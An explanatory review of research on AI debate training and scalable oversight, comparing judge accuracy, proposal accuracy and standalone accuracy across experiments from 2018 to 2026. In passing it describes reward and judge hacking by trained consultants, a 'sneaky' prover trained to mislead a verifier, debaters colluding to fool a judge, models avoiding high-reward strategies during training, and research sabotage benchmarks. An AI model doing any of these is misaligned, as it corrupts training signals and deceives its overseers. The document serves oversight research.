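# Does debate training make a model's own answers more accurate? The experimental evidence

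## What debate training is and what counts as a standalone answer

In debate training, two language models argue over a question and a judge decides which one won. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses that decision as the reward and adjusts the models' weights to make winning arguments more likely. The judge may be a person or another model, and is usually weaker at the task than the debaters. Debate training is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work its overseers cannot easily check.

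Developers who propose debate training mostly want the trained model's direct answers, and plan to hold no debates after training. They care about how often those answers are right when nobody argues back, which a debate experiment can easily fail to measure.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game for two players and a human judge. Both players see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Models train through self-play, improving by playing against themselves, as the Go program AlphaZero did.

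The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiments. If so, a player who opens with a false answer can expect to lose, and training should push both players towards true answers. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice choosing Alaska and Bob choosing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

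The same hope has a mathematical version. A judge that can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a single unopposed answer. If it instead judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to be that powerful.

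In the 2018 design, the players choose their own answers, so no one is forced to lie, and training can improve their opening answers. The paper also notes that at test time the debate can stop as soon as the players have stated their answers.

Irving and colleagues also list ways this could go wrong. Training might cycle. Both players could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. Playing the game might also take up capacity that the model could have used for knowing the answer. But they also suggest that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that a strong model might come to do it internally. If a debate-trained model acquired this habit, its answers would benefit even when no opponent challenged them.

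In the paper's own demonstration, two players debated images of handwritten digits before a judge, a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One player had to name the true digit and the other had to lie, and a search procedure picked the pixels each revealed. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when it saw six random pixels and on 88.9% when the debaters chose them. This is a large improvement in the judge, but the experiment could not test whether debate training improves the debaters' own answers, because the debaters were not trained and the experimenters had fixed which one would be right.

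### Training a model versus helping a judge

Many later experiments followed the same pattern and ran debates at inference time, using trained models without changing their weights. Such a debate produces a verdict, and the judge is the one who benefits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a recent example. Its instructions assign each debater one of two opposing statements, forbid the debaters to concede, and tell them to persuade the judge over three rounds. The finding in the title is about the people and models who judge.

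Debate training produces a trained model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition maths problems as "Alice" and to attack the solutions as "Bob". In Google DeepMind's post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that they keep only Alice's first response at deployment. Bob's role is to make the training signal accurate. They would count the debate as working even if Bob lied, as long as Alice's first answer was correct.

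A MATS research team that ran similar experiments in 2026 expects the same thing. It tracks the quality of the proposer's first answer because it imagines that in a typical deployment the model will generate a proposal with no debate afterwards.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton see one use for debates at inference time, in AI control, which means precautions meant to work even if the model is acting against its developers. Two models already inclined to act against their developers could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore suggest training with debate first, while the models are still not misaligned enough to collude, and then running an occasional full debate at test time to catch bad behaviour.

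Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what a developer would need to show before relying on such a model. The deployed model must make mistakes in no more than a small, bounded fraction of cases, in a setting where that many mistakes cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Debate training must continue during deployment so that the error rate doesn't drift. The developer also needs evidence that the model did not avoid high-reward strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced. Nobody yet knows how to get this evidence robustly, and Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques.

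In their arrangement, the model writes its answer with no opponent present, but a later debate about that answer is used in the next training update. The developer therefore relies less on trust than it may seem. A developer who stops the debates when training ends has a harder time showing that the answers are still accurate, because the accuracy then has to last without the debates that produced it.

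### Three measures of accuracy

Debate experiments report several kinds of accuracy, and a reader who takes one for another will misread the results.

- **Judge accuracy** is the share of debates in which the judge reaches the correct verdict.
- **Proposal accuracy** is the share of correct first answers by the proposer (the debater who answers the question), scored against an answer key before anyone reads a critique.
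- **Standalone accuracy** is the share of questions that the trained model answers correctly when no opponent, critique or judge has any part in producing the answer.

In one debate from the Google DeepMind runs, the judge reached the right verdict even though the proposer's answer was wrong. The question, slightly simplified, concerns three positive numbers whose product is 1. The sum of the numbers and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. The answer is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, which occurs when two of the three numbers are equal. In the debate, which Kenton and colleagues print from a late stage of training, the proposer answered (11√105 − 81)/2, or about 15.86. It had worked out a lower limit for the first sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic, whose job is to argue that the answer is wrong,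 objected that no permitted choice of the three numbers reaches that limit. The judge agreed with the critic.

The judge rejected a wrong answer, so this debate counts as a success for judge accuracy and a failure for proposal accuracy. It doesn't count toward standalone accuracy, which is measured by asking the trained model the question without a debate and comparing its reply with 22√11 − 57. If the model says 15.86 again, the user gets a wrong answer even though the judge ruled correctly in the debate.

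The same question could have gone four ways:

| Proposer's first answer | Judge's verdict | Proposal accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.86 (wrong) | rejects it | 0 | 1 |
| 15.86 (wrong) | accepts it | 0 | 0 |
| 15.97 (right) | accepts it | 1 | 1 |
| 15.97 (right) | rejects it | 1 | 0 |

The last row may look like an oddity, but the MATS runs drifted towards it while proposal accuracy was still rising.

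Another weakness of judge accuracy is that it depends on the answers being judged. If a judge approves every answer, its accuracy equals the proposal accuracy, so training that lifts the proposer from 60% to 75% raises the judge's accuracy by the same amount, even though the judge is no better at judging. Kenton and colleagues score the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of plain accuracy, partly because of such imbalances. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and gives no credit to a judge that always returns the same verdict.

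Proposal accuracy is informative only if the proposer is free to choose its answer. When the experimenter assigns the sides, a debater given the wrong side must give a wrong answer, so the experiment's design determines the share of correct answers. Experiments with assigned sides can still train a model and then test it alone, but their debates can't be used to track whether the model is learning to answer correctly.

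*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formally distinguishes winning a debate from being right. In each round *t*, the proposer predicts a label ŷₜ for a case and argues for it, and the debaters then receive a verdict ỹₜ from a verifier acting as judge. The true label is yₜ. In the usual competitive set-up, the proposer's loss is the number of rounds in which the verdict goes against it (ỹₜ ≠ ŷₜ), but the debate's success depends on the number of rounds in which the proposer's label is wrong (ŷₜ ≠ yₜ). The paper states that a proposer minimising the first count also does well on the second if both debaters already know how the verifier decides and each optimises its own loss. The proposer then always proposes the true label and backs it with an argument the opponent cannot refute. However, "true" here means true according to a rule that the verifier can confirm. Language-model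 judges come with no such guarantee, so experiments have to measure whether winning and being right go together.

### How unchallenged is an unchallenged answer?

Debate can influence an answer even if no critic has reviewed it. This section distinguishes three cases, because evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Under the debate prompt, the model writes its first answer before any critique exists, but with instructions to expect one. Kenton and colleagues tell Alice to prepare for "adversarial review" and warn that Bob will look for any error or omission, however subtle. They add that the judge may be less capable than Alice and will rely entirely on the explanation. In their runs, proposal accuracy is the accuracy of these first answers.

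**The answer under an ordinary prompt.** A person using the deployed model types a question without mentioning Bob, a judge or a reward. Training may have taught the model to check its algebra under any prompt, or only when the prompt announces an opponent. Proposal accuracy could look the same in either case. Leaving out the debate wording could also improve answers, since a model that isn't trying to win over a judge may put more of its effort into the problem. There is some reason to think the wording affects what the model writes. In one single-player transcript that Kenton and colleagues print, Alice makes up comments from Bob, who was not taking part, and has him approve a solution that was wrong.

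**The answer to a different kind of task.** A competition maths problem has one final answer and a key to check it against. People will also ask a deployed model to summarise long documents, do open-ended research or weigh one value against another. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their results is whether they extend to domains without a verifiable truth. Researchers could include debates on these tasks in training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to, or train only on maths and test what carries over. Either way, the answers are hard to score without a key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with smaller models and using a more powerful model, held out of the training, as a substitute for the truth.

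The third case also bears on whether debate training teaches honesty or only skill. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This makes honesty measurable wherever there is an answer key, but it also counts a model as more honest when it has only become better at algebra. We therefore can't tell from a higher maths score whether the training taught honesty or only skill. If a model trained on maths debates also became more truthful about, for example, the weaknesses of its own research plan, practice at algebra would be a much less convincing explanation.

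### Baselines and the performance gap recovered

To find out whether the arguing itself did any good, an experimenter needs comparison runs without it.

The usual baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model reads an answer and its verdict becomes the reward. Debate training with a model as judge is RLAIF with a critic added, so the natural comparison is the same judge without the critic. A known problem with RLAIF is reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors and its reward rises without a matching gain in correctness.

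In debate research, consultancy is a set-up in which a single model tries to convince the judge, unopposed. It can run at inference time without any training. When the judge's verdicts update the consultant's weights, consultancy is the same as single-player RLAIF. The MATS team calls its baseline consultancy and Google DeepMind calls its baseline RLAIF, but both serve the same purpose.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) serves as a rough upper reference for what training could achieve on the same questions. The reward comes from an answer key or a checker, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so there is no judge to fool. RLVR works only on tasks where a program can verify success, such as maths and much of coding, whereas debate is meant mainly for tasks where no program can. Kenton and colleagues point out that anyone who had an answer key would train on it directly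 and wouldn't need a judge.

Self-play complicates the comparison a little. In the Google DeepMind runs, one set of weights plays both roles under different prompts. Alice's reward *r* is the fraction of the judge's votes that favour her, Bob's is 1 − *r*, and training in both roles updates the same weights. The model that answers users after training has therefore also practised finding faults in solutions. That practice might improve its own solutions, but Kenton and colleagues raise the possibility that the two roles interfere with each other's learning. A gain over the single-player baseline can come from the better reward signal that critiques give, from the extra practice at finding faults, or from both, and the accuracy figure alone cannot show how much each contributed.

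Experimenters often sum up the comparison in one number, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{baseline}}{\text{upper reference}-\text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline reaches 70% accuracy, the upper reference 80% and debate training 74%, then debate training has recovered 40% of the gap. A score of zero means the method matched the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse.

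The meaning of the number depends on its two end points, which vary between experiments. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the original version, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for experiments in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The lower end point is the weak model's own accuracy, and the upper one is the accuracy of a strong model trained on the true labels. Kenton and colleagues use single-player RLAIF as the lower end point and RLVR as the upper one. Their lower end point is therefore a strong model that has already learned something from the weak judge, which is harder to beat than the judge's own accuracy, so percentages from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable. When the end points are close together, a small change in accuracy, or a small error in measuring it, becomes a large percentage. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues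 report corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy.

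## The first trained debaters, 2023 to 2024: better verdicts from the judge

The first researchers to train language models for debate wanted to know whether a judge could still find the truth once training had made both debaters more persuasive, so they measured the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the clearest success. After debate training, the judge picked the right answer about four percentage points more often. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model would answer more accurately by itself.

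### A reading test with the text hidden from the judge

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them short stories. The experimenters kept two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and gave each debater one to defend. Both debaters could read the passage. The judge saw only the question, the two options and the debaters' speeches, including any quotations from the passage. A program compared each quotation with the passage and marked those that didn't match, so the judge could easily spot invented evidence.

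In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, the judge must decide from short quotations why a family is travelling together. Debater A must argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plans for a large community with many children. Debater B must argue that they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars.

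Hiding the story from the judge is an easy way to imitate a gap in expertise, because even a capable judge then depends on what the debaters quote. Researchers first tried this with human judges. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help judges who had a limited time to skim the story. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely and let the debates run longer. Their judges made half as many errors with debate as with consultancy, the baseline with no opposing debater.

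Two studies from 2024 used language models as debaters without training them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues made existing models more persuasive by revising speeches after criticism and by best-of-N sampling (drawing several speeches and keeping the one the judge rates highest). Both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried best-of-N on a wider range of tasks and found a similar effect for reading comprehension but a weaker one elsewhere. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

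Best-of-N sampling selects from speeches the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes and could teach it to exploit weaknesses in the judge that sampling would rarely reveal. A protocol that works with untrained debaters might therefore fail with trained ones.

### Anthropic's progress update

Anthropic published the first results from trained debaters in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan. In the company's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater, a copy of Claude 2, write a single opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge model read both statements and scored each option. Each debater's reward was its own option's score minus the other's, which kept the game zero-sum.

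He then trained the judge as well, on the correct answers to a pool of 1,586 questions. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and to 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but saw only the question and options, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading the arguments better rather than from guessing better.

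Later versions of the debaters also beat earlier ones. But each accuracy figure is an average over the same mixed pool of weak and strong debaters, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects the judge's training. When Radhakrishnan compared debates between strong pairs with debates between weak pairs, he found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. He suspected that current models were not capable enough for one to appear. When one debater was much stronger than the other, however, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which of them was defending the true answer.

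### The New York University experiments

In July 2024, Samuel Arnesen of New York University posted *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) on the forum LessWrong, reporting preliminary results from his work with David Rein and Julian Michael. Each debater gave one speech. To get debaters of different strengths, the team combined four models with four best-of-N settings, for a total of 16 debaters. Only one of the four models had received preference training in addition to learning to imitate debate transcripts.

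The judge stayed fixed, and it was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. The team then ran two comparisons without an adversarial element in training:

- In **ensembled consultancy**, the judge scores a speech for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two results.
- In **double consultancy**, the judge reads both speeches together, but each speaker has trained to convince a judge who sees no rival speech.

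The judge's accuracy rose with the speakers' skill in these baselines too, so the preliminary results gave no reason to attribute the improvement to debate itself. A judge may simply do better with stronger speeches, whether or not the speakers were trained against each other.

The full experiment followed later that year. Each debate had two turns. Both debaters spoke simultaneously in each turn, and in the second they could answer each other's opening speech. The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, adapted to process a whole story. It first learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, most written by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by people.

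The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one. To produce the pairs, the model debated a copy of itself. One chosen side wrote two alternative speeches at each of its two turns, and the debate branched each time, giving the judge four complete debates to score. The reward for a closing speech was the judge's confidence in that side, and the reward for an opening speech was the average of that confidence over the two debates that followed from it.

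Standard DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target probability for preferring speech *y₀* to speech *y₁*:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0)-\gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ controls how much a difference in reward counts. The team set γ to 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% confident after the other, the target is σ(7 × 0.2), or about 0.80. Standard DPO would treat the first speech as the certain winner. In head-to-head debates, models trained with the graded targets beat models trained with the standard ones. The team ran two rounds of training, and each added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

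The team used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time, and it overstated its confidence. After the team fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from about 1,600 debates and consultancies, it was more accurate, and its stated confidence better matched how often it was right. They then kept it unchanged while training the debaters.

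On 433 test questions, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% after supervised fine-tuning to 67% after full training. In direct matches, the fully trained debater beat the version with only supervised fine-tuning 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose by four points over the same training, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' preference training used no correct answers. The judge was not trained on these debaters' speeches, so here, unlike in Anthropic's run, the improvement must have come from the debaters.

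Training also made the consultants more convincing. The judge accepted their position 36% of the time at the start of training and about half the time at the end. But the judge became no better at telling right positions from wrong ones.

### What made the verdicts better

Arnesen and colleagues compared the formats to find out where debate's advantage came from. These are the judge's accuracies across all stages of training:

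| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last come from showing the judge a case for each answer to compare. The debaters' ability to reply to each other could account for at most the remaining two. Irving and colleagues had expected much of the benefit to come from refutation, as in their example of the passport that would not arrive in time. In these debates refutation seems to have helped very little, since the judge was just as accurate when each debater spoke only once and could not reply.

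Those one-turn debates also allow a cleaner comparison with double consultancy, because the two look identical to the judge and only the speakers' training differs. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate-trained version than with any consultancy-trained version, though the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Competition during training thus made the speeches somewhat more useful to the judge, even though neither speaker could see the other's speech.

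By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' figure varied so much that it was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of what they quoted repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that neither group had trained against. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which debaters were stronger (a correlation of 0.98) but only loosely on the consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on their own judge, a mild form of judge hacking.

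Two things weaken the contrast with consultancy. First, in the one-turn version, the judge's accuracy tended to rise with the consultants' skill. This trend was too noisy to be significant, but it fits the preliminary results better than the headline finding does. Second, Arnesen's consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and in those cases they could increase their reward only by misleading the judge. A model in ordinary RLAIF chooses its own answer, so it can increase its reward by getting the answer right. Arnesen and colleagues themselves describe consultancy as a worst case of learning from a judge's feedback. A consultant free to choose its answer would have been a harder baseline to beat.

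### Why assigned sides hide the model's own answers

Two copies of the same trained model gave the speeches about the travelling family. One told the judge that the story explicitly states a missionary purpose, and the other that it explicitly states a financial one. Each copy's answer was assigned in its prompt, so the speeches don't show what the model would say if a user simply asked why the family was travelling.

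The training method makes this limitation worse. Every DPO pair consists of two speeches for the same answer, never one for the true answer and one for the false. The model learns which of two speeches for the missionary answer is more convincing, and separately does the same for the money answer. So even if the judge usually favors the true side, the training data doesn't teach the model that the true side is the better one to pick. In Anthropic's run, the rewards did differ between the two sides, but they couldn't teach the debaters which side to pick because the debaters didn't choose their sides.

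With assigned sides, judge accuracy can rise while the model's own answers stay exactly as they were. Suppose the judge gives every speech a strength, *t* for the speech defending the true answer and *f* for the speech defending the false one, and picks the true answer with probability σ(*t* − *f*). The numbers here are made up:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the speech for the true answer (*t*) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
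| Strength of the speech for the false answer (*f*) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge accuracy, σ(*t* − *f*) | 73% | 77% |
| Model's own answer correct, when asked directly | 66% | 66% |

Training has made the model better at defending both true and false answers. The judge is still right more often than before, because the true side gained 1.2 and the false side only 1.0. Against its earlier version, the trained model wins about 90% of the debates in which it has the true answer and half of those in which it has the false one, or 70% overall. Both published measures, win rate and judge accuracy, have gone up. Neither is calculated from the last row, so that figure could equally have been 56% or 76% after training.

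Getting better at finding quotations might help the true side more, because a story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one. The rise in quoted words fits this explanation. This skill might well improve the model's own answers to reading questions, but the model also spent half its training defending wrong answers, which could have made them less accurate. The results are compatible with either effect.

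The closest thing to a test of the debater's own answers is in an appendix. To sort the questions by difficulty, Arnesen and colleagues asked the debater which of the two options it would prefer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. However, the model had only been through supervised fine-tuning at that point, and they note that they had not optimised it to answer questions directly. The paper does not report the same figure for the fully trained debater, so we can't tell whether further training improved its choices.

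The judge was right in 77% of debates without ever seeing the story, while the debater's own answers were right only 66% of the time, even though it had the whole text. This is surely partly because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the more capable model. Still, a developer who held these debates and then deployed the debater alone would have given users the less accurate model.

Assigning sides made sense for Arnesen and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a judge could cope with a model that argues for falsehoods. It forced the debaters to argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time. The earlier post by samarnesen also raised the question of whether a trained debater picks the right answer when it has a choice, which he said might interest researchers who see debate as a way of aligning models. The team decided to study the judge first.

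Kenton's team let debaters choose a side in one variation of the 2024 study. But those debaters were untrained, so their choices could show only what the models could already do.

### Judge accuracy in 2026

Researchers have since resumed training debaters, letting the model choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues also used a frozen judge weaker than the debaters, which removed an oddity of the 2024 work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) extends Arnesen's code. Other studies still measure only the judge's performance, with mixed results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal find that debate beats the baselines when the weak judge is above a certain level of capability.

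*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as untrained debaters on ten obscure scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, their accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

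The human gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. About half of the improvement would have appeared if the debate had merely left people guessing. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it did not have this advantage. The study also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer a related question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

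Model judges started out much more accurate, but not all of them improved. With no mistaken belief planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of a statistically significant drop. In an automated training run, a drop like that would make the reward less accurate too. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges gave a significant improvement.

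Debate has also worked poorly on a task closer to what developers hope to use it for. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a November 2026 note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, tested it on a benchmark in which the judge must tell genuine AI safety research code from subtly sabotaged versions, which people do poorly. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge working alone. Many agents working in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage, scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of sabotaged from genuine code. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the project is still under way.

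## Weak supervisors and strong students: what arguments add to the training labels

Researchers can also use a judge's verdicts as training labels. A weak model reads arguments about a question and labels an answer right or wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then test the stronger model on its own to see whether the arguments improved its answers. Most of these experiments, however, don't train any model to argue.

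### Learning from a weaker teacher

The method comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether people could supervise models that know more than they do, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on the true answers to one set of questions. This weak supervisor then labels a second set.
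2. They fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The student answers the test questions without the supervisor, so its score measures its own accuracy. Steps 1 and 3 give the two end points used to calculate the performance gap recovered.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which reply people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to shape a model's behaviour.

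Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its teacher because the large model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. Their experiments support this. As *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes, the student beats its teacher even when the researchers freeze the large model's internal representations and train only a simple linear classifier on top. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the two models have learned different things, so a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher at 70% and end up at 75%.

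Students also copy their supervisors' mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would repeat every error and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but they could find that point only by checking the true answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. The team reduced the copying further by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

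The copying also matters for honesty. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what one believes to be true, and distinguish it from truthfulness, which depends on whether the report is true. Buhl and colleagues count any correct answer as honest. A student that knows the right answer but gives the one its supervisor would have given is dishonest by Burns and colleagues' definition. But the test only counts correct answers, so it can't separate this student from one that doesn't know the answer.

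The other obvious remedy is to improve the labels, which doesn't require debate. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that improving both the labels and the questions recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models on maths benchmarks. According to the paper, merely discarding wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, and students then do badly on hard ones.

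### Debates that advise the supervisor

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried to improve the labels in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by letting the supervisor read a debate first. Two copies of Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, take randomly assigned sides on whether a proposed answer is correct. The first debater argues its side, the second argues the opposite and lists flaws in the first debater's argument, and the first replies.

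The weak supervisor, Qwen-7B, then receives the transcript along with the question. It learns to use these transcripts from the true answers, then labels a new set of questions with the help of new debates. Lang and colleagues train four such supervisors, each with its own independently generated debates, and average their predictions to get the label. Finally, they train a fresh copy of Qwen-14B on the labels and test it on its own.

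They used four datasets, each converted into questions with a yes-or-no answer: SciQ (school science), BoolQ (factual yes-or-no questions), CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension) and AnthropicHH (which replies people prefer). They took at most 20,000 examples from each, and used half to train the supervisors and half to train the student. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets:

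| Dataset | Weak supervisor without debate | Student, labels without debate | Student, one supervisor with debates | Student, four supervisors with different debates | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1%) | 91.7 (50.0%) | 92.6 (76.5%) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3%) | 88.2 (56.4%) | 88.7 (69.2%) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4%) | 88.4 (39.1%) | 88.8 (56.5%) | 89.8 |
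| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0%) | 49.5 (35.0%) | 50.2 (70.0%) | 50.8 |

The percentages in brackets make the effect look larger than it is. On SciQ, the full method added 1.1 points of accuracy, or about one more correct answer in a hundred. The 70% recovery on AnthropicHH means little, because even the student trained on the true labels scored near chance, so there was little gap to recover.

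With a single supervisor, the debates added only 0.2 points on each of the first three datasets. Four supervisors that shared the same debates did hardly better than one, so the larger gain depended on having four different debates about each question. The student's accuracy fell when debates ran longer than three turns, and Lang and colleagues observed that Qwen-14B had trouble following long transcripts.

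Debate also beat two other ways of using the strong model's knowledge. One was consultancy on a randomly chosen side, which Lang and colleagues admit is easy to beat. The other was market-making, in which a single model argues against whichever answer the supervisor currently prefers. Both alternatives stopped after one turn, so supervisors that read debates had more text to learn from.

Refutation may not be what helped. In the example Lang and colleagues print, the question is what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The second debater claims that electromagnets can hold iron but are too weak to lift it. The first replies that they do lift it, and that the opponent is wrong to think people use them for holding. Lang and colleagues find this rebuttal convincing, but the debater offers no evidence, and people do use electromagnets for holding. A supervisor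 could have learned as much from the first debater's opening speech alone.

Lang and colleagues describe their work as the first simple combination of debate-like oversight with weak-to-strong training, but *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) described a very similar method a year earlier. Two auxiliary models argued over SciQ answers for several rounds, and a weak teacher read their final explanations before labelling the data for a student. The strong model can also help without arguing. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Li and colleagues have it write small decision trees for each example, and the weak model picks out the informative parts.

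In Lang's experiment, no model was rewarded for winning a debate. The debaters were prompted, and their weights never changed. The student was a separate copy that saw questions and labels but took no part in the debates, so its gain in accuracy is evidence about the effect of the labels rather than the effect of debate training.

### A helpful prover, a deceptive prover and a small verifier

An earlier OpenAI experiment did train a model to be convincing. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions to grade-school maths problems that people could easily check. A large model, the prover, wrote the solutions under one of two prompts. It was trained to write correct solutions that would convince a much smaller model, the verifier, when prompted to be "helpful", and wrong solutions that would convince it when prompted to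 be "sneaky". Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

The training went in rounds. First the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the answer key and a mixture of solutions from earlier provers. Then the prover trained by reinforcement learning against that verifier. Suppose *V′* is the verifier's score for a solution, shifted so that the average solution to the same problem gets zero. The prover's reward was

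$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover was meant to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones. A wrong solution with a score of 1.5 therefore gave the sneaky prover a reward of 1.5 and the helpful prover a reward of -1.5. In the next round, the verifier also trained on the sneaky prover's new misleading solutions.

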